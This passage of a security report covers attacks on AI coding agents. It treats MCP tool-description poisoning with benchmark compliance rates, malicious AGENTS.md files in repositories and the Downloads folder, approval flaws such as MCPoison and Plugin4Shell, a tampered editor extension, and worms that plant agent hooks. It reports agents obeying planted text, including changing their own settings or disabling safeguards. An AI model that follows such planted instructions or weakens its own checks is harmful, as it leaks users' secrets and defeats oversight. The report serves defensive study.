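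Three weeks later, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) described the same problem as a failure of two protections in MCP. Clients are supposed to get the user's consent before a tool runs, but a tool's description influences the model before any tool runs. MCP also keeps server connections separate, but the model reads text from all of them and can carry data or instructions from one to another.

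### How often models comply

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of these attacks. It added a poisoned tool to the tool lists of 45 real MCP servers and gave 20 model configurations ordinary requests in 1,348 test cases. An attack succeeded if the model called one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the planted instruction. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the rate for OpenAI's o1-mini was 72.8%. Models rarely recognized the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the planted text.

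More capable models were often more vulnerable. The small model Qwen3-8b complied with planted instructions in 14.0% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more capable models being better at following instructions, including planted ones.

Results for the same model can differ greatly between tests. In *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), tool poisoning worked on GPT-4o in 25.1% of runs. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), Liu, Tang and colleagues report 99.7% for the same model. They ran 32 test cases five times each in a sandbox and counted an attack as successful only if they found its effects in files or logs. That standard is strict, so the higher rate probably comes from the choice of attacks and the agent setup.

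*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) has the most useful recent figures because it tested newer models and executed the tool calls. The July 2026 tests combined 18 models with 45 attacks and 12 ways of building an agent (11 software frameworks and a direct connection to a model). Each agent had access to a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server recorded any request sent to the supposed attacker.

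Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs that produced a result, or 22.9%. The rate depended mainly on the model:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret reached the recording server in 255 runs, about 2.8% of the total. In about half of the successful attacks, the model called a tool on the malicious server, which logged the call but did not send the web request. A real attacker's server could send that request, so the 2.8% figure understates the danger.

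Newer models are not always safer. The three newest Anthropic models in the test all complied in less than 2% of runs, but Mistral Large 3 did much worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is how much each company has invested in safety training. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in only 10 runs, but in 4 of them it made the harmful call after identifying the text as a prompt injection (planted instructions meant to hijack a model).

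*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared two older models with three newer ones and also found uneven progress. Of five attacks that relied on how a tool was described, three had success rates 13 to 18 percentage points lower against the newer models. The other two did not change, and one of them had never worked. Attacks on weaknesses in the protocol still succeeded at least 94% of the time on average.

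Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks they examined checks tool descriptions for planted instructions, limits their length or compares them with earlier versions. They sent five reports of the problem to four vendors, who rejected all of them. The security policy of Haystack, one of the frameworks, makes applications responsible for validating outside input. LangChain gave OX Security a similar answer about local server commands.

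There is less evidence on how common poisoned descriptions are. Liu and colleagues' survey of skills cites early research that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of MCP servers. Such figures depend heavily on the detector. A simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested wrongly flagged 7.2% of harmless descriptions, so a survey using a similar scanner could report a rate above 5% even if no server were malicious.

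### Rule files attached to every request

Instruction files in a repository can influence the model in the same way. The Miasma worm, for example, planted a Cursor rule. Prompt Security's *When your repo starts talking* reports that VS Code automatically includes a repository's AGENTS.md file in chat. In the company's demonstration, a harmless-looking file led the agent to email internal data to an outsider. *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) dates this finding to December 2025 and says that VS Code adds the file to every Copilot Chat request.

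According to the same article, AGENTS.md remains in the model's context even after the agent summarizes a long conversation. A planted instruction can therefore outlast the user's early messages. An attacker also doesn't need to commit to the repository to change the file. NVIDIA studied how a malicious dependency could alter AGENTS.md to redirect Codex, and recommends pinning dependencies and monitoring the file for unexpected changes.

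These files also have legitimate uses, such as applying a team's coding conventions to every request. A model therefore can't simply ignore their instructions the way it might ignore those in a web page. It has to judge whether each instruction plausibly belongs to the project.

### The file in the Downloads folder

An instruction file can also reach an agent outside a repository. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attack on one of the company's customers. A coding agent working in the Downloads folder had followed an AGENTS.md file there that resembled ordinary engineering notes, and had tried to install function-color, a known malicious npm package. Forever Security, which sells software for monitoring agents, says it stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran.

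Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers showed that a web page could have saved it without a click, but they have no evidence that one did. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), BleepingComputer journalists tested the demonstration page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file with only a download notification, while Brave asked first. For the file to take effect, the user also has to start an agent in the folder, perhaps to tidy it or work on a new download. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run agents there, but these customers are companies, so the share of individual users may be much lower.

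Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports the company's tests of Codex. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Under those conditions, Codex followed the planted file in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware. It refused blunt requests to install a package. The file also led Codex to change its own settings so that the host program would automatically run the attacker's command in every later session, whatever folder the user opened, without giving the model a chance to refuse.

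For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to route the agent's connection to Anthropic through an attacker's server, which would expose the user's login token. Claude Code complied about half the time. The two rates are not directly comparable because the attacks were different. More agents may now read a planted AGENTS.md. Since September 2026, Claude Code has used one if the folder has no CLAUDE.md, its own instruction file, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

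Operating systems already ask for approval before running a downloaded program, and an agent could similarly ask before following an instruction file in Downloads. Claude Code already makes an exception for the home directory, where trust lasts for only one session. Forever Security is therefore too pessimistic when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because agents are supposed to follow instruction files.

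### How planted text differs from host-run code

A hook runs whenever its event occurs, but planted text works only if the model follows it. Training can therefore reduce the risk, as the low rates for some recent models show. A low rate still matters if many people are exposed. If each of *n* attempts succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

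If attempts were independent, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of 1.5% would give a 78% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole experiment, 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result. A text that fails against a model will usually fail again, but an attacker who finds one that works can keep using it.

The model also has to act through its tools, so permission prompts and sandboxes may still block a harmful action. This protection is weaker when the harmful part is a small change to something the user requested. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks that altered a detail of a legitimate call, such as an email's recipient, succeeded most often, at 46.7%. A user who expects the agent to send an email may approve it without checking the address. Some agents also run without permission prompts. According to Backslash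 Security, Codex's unattended mode doesn't ask for approval of individual commands, including those that result from instructions in an AGENTS.md file.

### Showing and scanning the text

Invariant Labs recommends that clients show users the full tool descriptions, including any parts meant for the model. This would help a careful user with a few tools, but someone with several servers may have to read dozens of descriptions, and a server can change them after approval. The display may also be incomplete. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (April 2025) showed that control codes could hide parts of a description in an early version of Claude Code. Trail of Bits later released a wrapper for MCP servers that can remove these codes (*We built the security layer MCP always needed*, 2025).

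Automated scanning requires less of the user. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner for poisoned descriptions ten days after the company's first report. But scanners that look for suspicious patterns miss many attacks, because an attacker can express the same request in ordinary language. The scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli tested caught 20 of their 45 attacks. Conventional antivirus tools may find nothing. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill file that contained instructions to steal credentials and went undetected for almost two months.

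A language model can judge the meaning of a tool description, but general-purpose safety filters are poorly suited to detecting poisoned ones. When Liu, Tang and colleagues added such a filter to GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 84.4%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose slightly, perhaps by chance. The researchers suggest that these filters screen for openly malicious requests, while a poisoned description presents the harmful action as a requirement of the tool.

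Specialized scanners do better. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches skill files for 530 patterns and sends only the matching passages to a language model. On 1,650 files, it caught 76.9% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, while two existing tools wrongly flagged 17.4% and 50.4%. But Yang and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the scanner. An attacker who did could try to write a file that matches none of the patterns, which the language model would not see under the default settings.

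Another approach is to replace the supplied description. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes TRUSTDESC, a proposal to generate a new description from the tool's code. This is harder to do for remote servers, since their operators don't have to publish the code.

### Separating servers and limiting the model

Keeping servers in separate processes doesn't help if a single model reads all their descriptions. A stronger separation would give the model only the descriptions needed for the current task, or use a different model session for each server and restrict what passes between them. Invariant Labs recommends controlling the flow of data between servers. The controls would have to allow some transfers, because users connect several servers partly so the agent can combine them, for example by emailing the results of a database query.

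Simple checks can block particular attacks. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, rejects a tool that has the same name as an existing tool. This stopped 250 runs before anything reached the model and helped reduce the framework's attack success rate to 16.6%, compared with 23% to 26% for most other frameworks. An attacker could avoid the check by choosing a different name.

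A host program can also restrict what the model does after it reads untrusted text. With MCP, this may mean restricting the whole session, because the tool descriptions are in the model's context from the start. The restrictions must therefore still allow useful work. An agent that cannot read credentials or contact unknown servers could still edit code and run tests, and most attacks that steal secrets would fail. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra recommend this kind of least-privilege access to files and outside services.

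The AG2 framework had a similar restriction by accident. It rarely completed the outgoing calls that poisoned descriptions asked for, so only 4.6% of attacks succeeded and the recording server received no requests. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against treating AG2 as secure, since the models still tried to make the calls. Restricting network access would not prevent the email attack, because the agent needs to contact the mail server to do what the user asked. For this attack, Wang and colleagues suggest comparing each proposed call with the user's request before running the call. Checking the recipient's address would have caught the change in Invariant Labs' experiment, but when a request leaves such details to the agent, as many do, there is no exact value to compare.

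## Approved extensions that change afterwards

An agent program may rely on a user's approval of an extension for months. If the extension changes in that time, the old approval can authorize code that did not exist when the user gave it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because the program checks something once and later uses it without checking again. Even a user who reads every hook and server definition in a repository before approving it is exposed to changes made in later commits.

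### What an approval is tied to

When a user approves an extension *x*, the agent program stores an identifier for it, *k(x)*. If the program later finds an extension *x′*, it runs it without asking as long as

*k(x′)* = *k(x)*.

The approval therefore covers every extension with the same identifier, including extensions not yet written. The number covered depends on what the program uses as the identifier.

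| Identifier | What can change under the old approval | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Any file in the folder | Anyone who can commit to the repository |
| Name | The command behind the name | Anyone who can edit the definition |
| Version | The files a user receives under that version number | Whoever controls the registry or a copy of it |
| Commit | Nothing in that snapshot, if the program checks what it fetched | The repository's owner, if the program doesn't check |
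| Content | Only what the hash leaves out, such as code that the extension downloads | Whoever controls the omitted part |

A version number identifies particular code only as long as the registry never replaces a published version and nobody alters the copy on its way to the user. A commit hash is stronger because Git calculates it from the files in a snapshot and their history, so any change to a file produces a different hash. A content hash works in the same way but can also cover files outside a Git repository. In both cases, the program has to calculate the hash from the code it is about to run, rather than trust a version number or hash that arrives with the code.

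### Trust in a folder

Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes how Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI handled changed settings in a folder the user had already trusted. In the basic case, a developer trusted a repository that defined a harmless MCP server, and someone with commit access later changed the command that started the server. After the developer downloaded the new commit, all three agents ran the changed command without asking when opened.

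The researchers found nine more ways to exploit the same gap in Claude Code, all through files that arrive with the repository. Some ran commands, while others leaked data or planted instructions. In Codex, a changed settings file could also affect the sandbox, the approval policy and the choice of model provider. Gemini CLI listed a project's MCP servers when it first asked the user to trust the folder, but it did not ask again when the servers changed. Agents can also change the settings themselves. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that malicious web pages could get agents to disable their own safeguards.

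Mindgard reported its findings to the three companies in February 2026. None of them disputed the behaviour, but all three closed the reports without a fix. According to Mindgard, they gave these reasons:

- Anthropic said that trusting a workspace means trusting the repository's contents as they develop, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch bad changes.
- OpenAI said that the user had already trusted the repository and that repeated prompts could cause approval fatigue, in which people accept prompts without reading them. It added that developers could face overlapping prompts if every tool asked separately.
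- Google said that the behaviour was intended, since trust applies to the folder's path.

Mindgard objects that the people who can commit to a repository change over time. An approval that the user gave in January also covers commits by a contractor who joins in July or a thief with a stolen access token. Mindgard also doubts that code review will catch malicious changes. A reviewer of a forty-file contribution may miss one altered word in a settings file, or may not know that the word determines which program starts. Mindgard answers OpenAI's point about fatigue by arguing that projects rarely change their server and hook definitions, so most users would see no prompts in an ordinary week.

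There is a stronger argument for the companies' position than those in the replies Mindgard reports. An attacker who can commit to a trusted repository can also put malicious code in its tests or build scripts, which the developer will probably run soon, and a new prompt when agent settings change would not prevent this. The prompt would still help a developer who opens the folder only to read or edit. It would also help during the brief period between downloading a commit and inspecting it, when an agent can already start the project's servers.

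Mindgard claims that prompts would be rare but gives no measurements, and the number would depend on which files are checked for changes. Server definitions may stay the same for months, but the scripts that hooks run, which Mindgard also wants to check, probably change more often. OpenAI has become less worried about prompt fatigue in at least one case, since Codex now asks users to review new and altered hooks.

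Mindgard proposes a hash check like the one Codex now uses for hooks, but covering all the relevant settings files and any files they refer to. If a hash differed at the start of a session, the agent would show the user what had changed and who had committed the change, then wait for a new approval. The committer's name is weak evidence, because Git lets people enter any name unless the project requires signed commits. The comparison would take little compute, and Codex already calculated a fingerprint of the project configuration when Mindgard tested it. According to its documentation, VS Code similarly requires users to confirm their trust in an MCP server again after the server's configuration changes.

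### Trust in a server's name

Cursor had a narrower version of the problem in 2025. It asked the user to approve each MCP server when it first found the server in a project. But Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that Cursor tied the approval to the server's name. If someone changed the server's command or arguments but kept the name, Cursor would run the new version without asking again. The researchers, who work for Check Point, called the flaw MCPoison.

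An attacker with write access to a shared repository could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change its command. The new command ran on the colleague's machine each time Cursor opened the project, so a single approval could give the attacker lasting access. The attacker could also take over a server that one colleague had added and others had approved.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 with a fix on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the fix, but the researchers tested the new version and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, now triggers a prompt. Mindgard cites these thirteen days as evidence that the other companies could fix their own products quickly.

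Comparing the exact text is easy to implement and hard to evade, but it also causes some needless prompts, for instance after a formatter has tidied the file. Cursor could instead compare only the parts of the definition that affect what runs, but its developers would have to identify every such part, and any they missed would become a new way around the approval. The environment variables that Datadog used against Claude Code show how easy such a part is to overlook.

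Check Point Research found a related flaw in Codex, which once tied trust to the location of a configuration file, so an attacker could get a harmless entry accepted and replace it later.

### Plugin4Shell

Plugins often come from a marketplace, a catalogue that lists where to fetch each one. To keep a plugin from changing after review, the marketplace can pin it to a commit by recording the commit's 40-character hash. The agent should then install only that snapshot. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that GitHub's documentation for Copilot describes pinned plugins as safe from later changes to the repository's branches.

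In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested a plugin's pinned commit but did not calculate the identifier of the files they received to check that it matched. Because names in Git can be ambiguous, the owner of a plugin's repository could make a request for the pinned commit return different code. The agent would then install that code as if it were the reviewed version, even though the marketplace's pin was correct.

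The attacker had to control the plugin's repository, and could be a dishonest author, someone who had stolen a maintainer's account, or a new owner. The attack could work even if the marketplace was honest and its reviewers were competent.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because it needs no action from the victim, but that is true only if the agent updates plugins automatically. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, writes that Claude Code and Codex do this by default, so an attacker could replace an installed plugin. According to Rubinlake, Claude Code does this by default only for official marketplaces. Where automatic updates are off, the attacker has to wait until someone installs or updates the plugin.

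*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the missing check as one line of code that identifies what the agent has fetched and stops the installation if it doesn't match the pin. AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and told all four vendors in June, three months before publishing.

| Agent | Fix | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, but the release notes do not mention it |
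| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | The changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | Digital Matters found no sign of a fix in the changelog on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google told AIR on 4 August that it was retiring the product |

Google moved consumer users of Gemini CLI to another tool, Antigravity CLI, in June. People who still use Gemini CLI therefore have to switch products or stop relying on pins. Organizations that use Copilot can limit who may add plugin sources and check who owns the repositories their pins point to, which Digital Matters recommends for every agent.

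AIR says that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem. AIR has an interest in saying so, since it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says neither was affected. But the technical argument is sound, because the agent fetches the plugin and only the agent can check what it fetched. A marketplace could accept only plugins from hosting services that reject misleading branch names, which in practice means GitHub. This would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI, where the ambiguity arose in a different way.

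Digital Matters found no CVE number for Plugin4Shell. The Hacker News reported on 18 September that none of the four vendors had published an advisory either. Many companies find outdated software by comparing installed versions with public lists of known flaws, and this method would not have flagged an old copy of Claude Code or Codex.

### Code outside the approved files

An agent could verify every file in an extension and still run unapproved code, because the extension can fetch more content from elsewhere. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how the company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026. AIR built a harmless-looking skill that sent agents to a web address for further instructions, placed it in popular marketplaces and advertised it. After the skill had passed every check, AIR replaced the content at the address.

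The skill's own files did not need to change, so a hash of them would still have matched. The scanners had nothing malicious to find at the time of the review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they included scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The company AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but Hoppe separates such company claims from what he could confirm through public GitHub records.

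TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and, after people began using the copies, added code to steal credentials. Because the skill itself changed, an approval tied to its content would have lapsed at the update.

Local MCP servers often have a similar weakness. Many definitions use a tool such as npx to download the server's package at launch. If the definition names the package without a version, a later launch can fetch a newer release. Because the definition has not changed, Cursor's improved approval prompt does not appear, and a hash of the settings file stays the same. The package's publisher, or anyone who steals the publisher's account, can change what runs on every machine with that definition.

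Adding an exact version to the definition keeps the package itself from moving to a new release, but npx still chooses the versions of its dependencies without the project's lockfile. The axios attack spread through such an indirect dependency. A team can pin the dependencies' versions too by installing the server as an ordinary project dependency, with a lockfile that contains hashes, and having the definition start the installed copy.

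Plugins are also not always pinned to a specific version. Red Hat (2026) points out that a user who reinstalls an unpinned plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. One malicious commit can therefore reach everyone who installs the plugin until someone removes the commit. A plugin's parts can also call one another. For example, a skill may invoke a command that runs a script, and the script may contact an MCP server. Red Hat notes that the user agreed only to the installation and never considered these steps separately.

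Users cannot verify the code that a remote MCP server runs. Their approval is in effect tied to a web address, and the operator can change the program behind it at any time. An agent can record the server's tool descriptions and ask for approval again if they change, which would catch some attacks. This check cannot detect a server that keeps the same descriptions but starts copying the data it receives.

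### The Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace

Code can also change between the publisher and the user. Anthropic publishes an extension that adds Claude Code to editors such as VS Code and Cursor. Cursor gets its extensions from a public registry called Open VSX and serves them from its own cache, which stores copies to speed up downloads. On 29 October 2026, an attacker replaced copies of the Claude Code extension in that cache.

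According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the tampered extension was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. It collected details about the user's machine, added the attacker's SSH key to the machine's accepted keys, and tried to open a connection through which the attacker could log in. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports the information gathering and the attempted connection.

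The attempt to gain remote access failed on most machines because the malicious code contained errors and turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which editor extensions normally lack. The extension still left scripts that tried to reconnect about once a minute. These kept running after users uninstalled the extension, so Cursor published separate cleanup tools. Cursor also told affected users to replace any credentials their machines could access. The hosting provider took the attacker's server offline.

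Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to a supplier. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for Cursor, and Fireworks exposed the key. The attacker used it to copy records of coding-agent sessions, a few of which contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. With these credentials, the attacker got into some of Cursor's internal tools and found another credential that gave access to the extension cache.

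Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received the tampered extension. Its first notice named only version 2.1.313, and it later added 2.1.312. Rojas (2026) points out in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* that the tampered copies had Anthropic's genuine extension ID. A user who checked the publisher's name would have seen nothing wrong, and requesting version 2.1.312 or 2.1.313 specifically would not have helped.

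Open VSX never contained the malware. Microsoft said that its own extension marketplace and Anthropic's npm package were also unaffected. A clean copy was therefore available throughout the attack. If the editor had compared each download with a hash from Open VSX, or checked a signature that only Anthropic could produce, it could have rejected the tampered files. Neither check would have stopped the second LiteLLM attack, on 21 October 2026, because the attacker controlled the pipeline that built and signed the official release.

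After the attack, Cursor verified that every other extension in its marketplace was authentic and rebuilt the store. It says the attack did not affect the plugins in its separate marketplace for agents.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updates are designed to install new code under an earlier approval. The user agrees once to receive whatever the publisher releases, often unknowingly, because the option may be on by default. A malicious release then reaches users as quickly as a legitimate one. Trent recommends that users turn off automatic updates for plugins if the agent does not fully verify what it downloads.

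Automatic updates bring security fixes to users quickly, including those who never read security news. Anthropic released its fix for Plugin4Shell on 16 June and AIR published the flaw on 17 September, so anyone whose copy of Claude Code updated itself had the fix three months before attackers could read about the flaw. A user who had pinned Claude Code to an older version for safety would still have been vulnerable. Pinning keeps known flaws in place along with known code, so someone has to be responsible for updating the pinned version.

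Users can reasonably let the agent program update itself while pinning third-party plugins to a fixed version. The program's vendor already has extensive access to the machine and regularly fixes flaws in the program. A third-party plugin has fewer users to notice a problem, and many plugins are small enough that someone can read the changes before updating the pinned version. This division is less clear for extensions from a major vendor, as users who trusted Anthropic's name in Cursor's marketplace discovered.

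Waiting a day before installing new releases, as some package managers now do, would avoid many short attacks. The tampered extension was available for only about eleven hours. But the delay helps only if the updater measures the age of the file itself. If an attacker replaces the file for a week-old version, an updater that checks only the release date will accept the new file immediately.

An updater can exempt security fixes from the delay only if the vendor labels them. Cursor's release notes for version 1.3 did not mention MCPoison, and Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 did not mention Plugin4Shell, so an updater that delays ordinary releases would have delayed both fixes. A vendor may have good reason to leave a flaw out of its release notes while competitors still have the same flaw, because the notes could alert attackers.

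## Worms that spread through agent and editor settings

Since September 2025, the Shai-Hulud family of worms, which includes Miasma, has spread by stealing software developers' credentials and using them to infect their projects. The first versions ran only when someone installed an infected package. By June 2026, the family was also using session-start hooks, folder-open tasks and always-attached rule files.

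The versions share code but may have different authors. OpenSourceMalware's *Mini Shai-Hulud Weaponizes Tasks.JSON Files* reports that security companies attribute the April 2026 version to the group TeamPCP, but nobody has established whether it wrote the original. The worm's source code became public on 12 May 2026. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, copycats soon followed, which makes later attacks harder to attribute.

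### Shai-Hulud in 2025

The security company Socket disclosed the first wave on 15 September 2025, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025). When a developer installed an infected npm package, an install script searched the machine for credentials. If it found an npm token, the worm added itself to the 20 most popular packages the token could publish and released new versions of them, KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports. The worm also looked for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Sam Saccone had warned npm about this kind of worm in 2016.

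On 23 September, CISA reported over 500 infected packages. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) reported over 180 the same day, probably from an earlier tally. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* later reported over 700.

A second wave in November could infect up to 100 packages per victim. It published the stolen secrets in about 26,300 public GitHub repositories, according to the security company Aikido. If the worm could not log in to GitHub or npm, it deleted the files in the user's home folder.

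### Mini Shai-Hulud and the move into settings files

On 29 April 2026, a version called Mini Shai-Hulud infected four npm packages used to build SAP business applications. Besides using an install script, it committed a folder-open task for VS Code and a session-start hook for Claude Code to the victim's repositories. It could commit them to up to fifty branches (parallel versions of the code) per repository. The Claude Code hook was new, but OpenSourceMalware disputes descriptions of the VS Code task as novel, because attackers linked to North Korea had used the same method since late 2025.

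The next wave, on 11 May, began with TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript libraries. Akamai (2026) reports that attackers hijacked its release process by tampering with the build system's cache. The attack then spread to packages from Mistral AI, UiPath and others. According to OpenSourceMalware, the worm committed hooks and tasks to infected repositories under a false author name that made them look like Claude Code's work.

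On 19 May, attackers used a stolen maintainer account to infect the AntV charting libraries and many other packages. *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* (Carlsen-Phelan, 2026) reports that this version of the worm searched the developer's disk for other projects with Claude Code or VS Code settings and added its hooks to those too, so one infected dependency could affect many unrelated projects on the same machine. The April version had already planted a Claude Code hook, although Carlsen-Phelan calls the May attack the first supply chain attack designed to persist through coding-agent sessions. The May version looked for secrets in more than 80 environment variables and 130 file locations, including those of password managers and cryptocurrency wallets.

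### Miasma and Hades

Miasma, a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, appeared on 1 June 2026 in npm packages published by Red Hat. It added tools for stealing Azure and Google Cloud credentials, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*. Two days later, one set of attacks infected npm packages through the automatic node-gyp builds described earlier, while another committed the worm directly to GitHub repositories.

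SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) documents the direct commits, which added the malware and the launch settings described earlier. Some also set the project's test command to run the malware. SafeDep searched GitHub and found 123 repositories with the worm's hooks. The true number was probably higher, because GitHub's code search covers only default branches.

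The Hades version, identified on 8 June, infected Python packages, many of them for biology research and machine learning. Some packages used a startup file to run the worm whenever Python started, and others ran it when a program imported them. StepSecurity (2026) found that Hades planted instructions or hooks for 14 AI tools and tried to copy itself over SSH to other machines the developer could access.

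The Hacker News (2026) reported 19 Hades packages, while Orca Security counted 26 packages containing 37 malicious files. SC Media reports that Socket later found another 23 infected package versions. These figures differ partly because they use different units. One package can have several infected versions, and one version can include several files.

### Attacks since npm turned install scripts off

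On 4 August 2026, less than a month after npm 12 began blocking install scripts by default, attackers compromised the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 600 million downloads a month. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026) calls this version of the worm ChainDrop. ChainDrop still relied on an install script to infect new machines, so many developers and build servers had presumably not upgraded npm. Yassin and Rapoport's *Shai-Hulud's New Frontier* (2026) reports that it also committed hooks and folder-open tasks, which npm 12 doesn't block, to every branch it could reach.

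According to GitGuardian (2026), the attackers published malicious packages for almost fifteen hours. CPO Magazine's *Self-Propagating Malware ChainDrop Hits Over 400 NPM Packages* (2026) cites Microsoft's count of over 400 packages and Aikido's count of at least 868, covering more than 1,380 versions. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* (2026) counts 2,225 versions.

In September, Aikido found an already documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases that had passed npm's malware scanning (Woollacott, 2026, *Is Shai-Hulud back?*). On 8 October, another version infected Tensorlake's official npm package. It targeted Claude configuration files as well as cloud credentials (Cross, 2026, *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*).

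| Start | Version | Reported size | What started the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Shai-Hulud | Over 500 npm packages (CISA, 23 September) | Install scripts |
| November 2025 | Shai-Hulud, second wave | 800 npm packages (Koi Security, cited by Kroll) | Install scripts |
| 29 April 2026 | Mini Shai-Hulud | 4 npm packages and over 1,000 repositories (OpenSourceMalware) | Install scripts, session-start hooks, folder-open tasks |
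| 11 May 2026 | Mini Shai-Hulud | 401 package versions in five hours (SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages*) | Package installation or import, then hooks and tasks |
| 19 May 2026 | Mini Shai-Hulud | About 323 npm packages (Carlsen-Phelan) | Install scripts, hooks and tasks |
| 1 June 2026 | Miasma | 32 npm packages (OpenSourceMalware) | Install scripts, hooks and tasks |
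| 3 June 2026 | Miasma | 57 npm packages and 123 repositories (SafeDep) | Automatic builds, hooks, tasks, Cursor rules, test scripts |
| 8 June 2026 | Hades | 26 Python packages (Orca Security) | Python startup files or imports, then agent and editor settings |
| 4 August 2026 | ChainDrop | At least 868 npm packages (Aikido, cited by CPO Magazine) | Install scripts, hooks and tasks |

### How the infection outlives the package

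Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, describes the worm's cycle through repositories. Combined with its spread through packages, it has six stages:

1. A developer installs an infected package, or opens an infected repository in an editor or coding agent.
2. The worm collects credentials from the machine. On a build server, it also reads secrets from the memory of running programs.
3. With a stolen GitHub token, it lists every repository the victim can change.
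4. It commits itself to those repositories, along with settings that will launch it.
5. If it has also stolen publishing credentials, it releases infected versions of the victim's packages.
6. A colleague or another user opens one of the repositories or installs one of the packages, and the cycle begins again.

Removing infected packages from a registry interrupts only the worm's spread through packages. The worm can still spread through repositories, because the hooks and tasks are now part of their code. Uninstalling the package doesn't remove them, so a developer who cleans a laptop can reinfect it by downloading the project again.

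### The forged commits in one maintainer's repositories

Within 49 seconds on 3 June 2026, Miasma committed the same six-file change to five repositories belonging to the developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu. The best known, a library for displaying tables, had about 1,225 stars on GitHub. In *The Bot That Never Was* (2026), written while he was locked out of his account, Florescu explains that the commits appeared to come from GitHub's automation bot. The author name was false, and the commits were unsigned.

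After regaining access, Florescu found that the worm had also infected a second branch of each repository. *Miasma worm, Part 2* (Florescu, 2026) describes the commits on these branches as much harder to notice. The worm had backdated them, in one case to November 2023, and given them routine descriptions and his own name, so anyone looking only for the false bot would have missed them.

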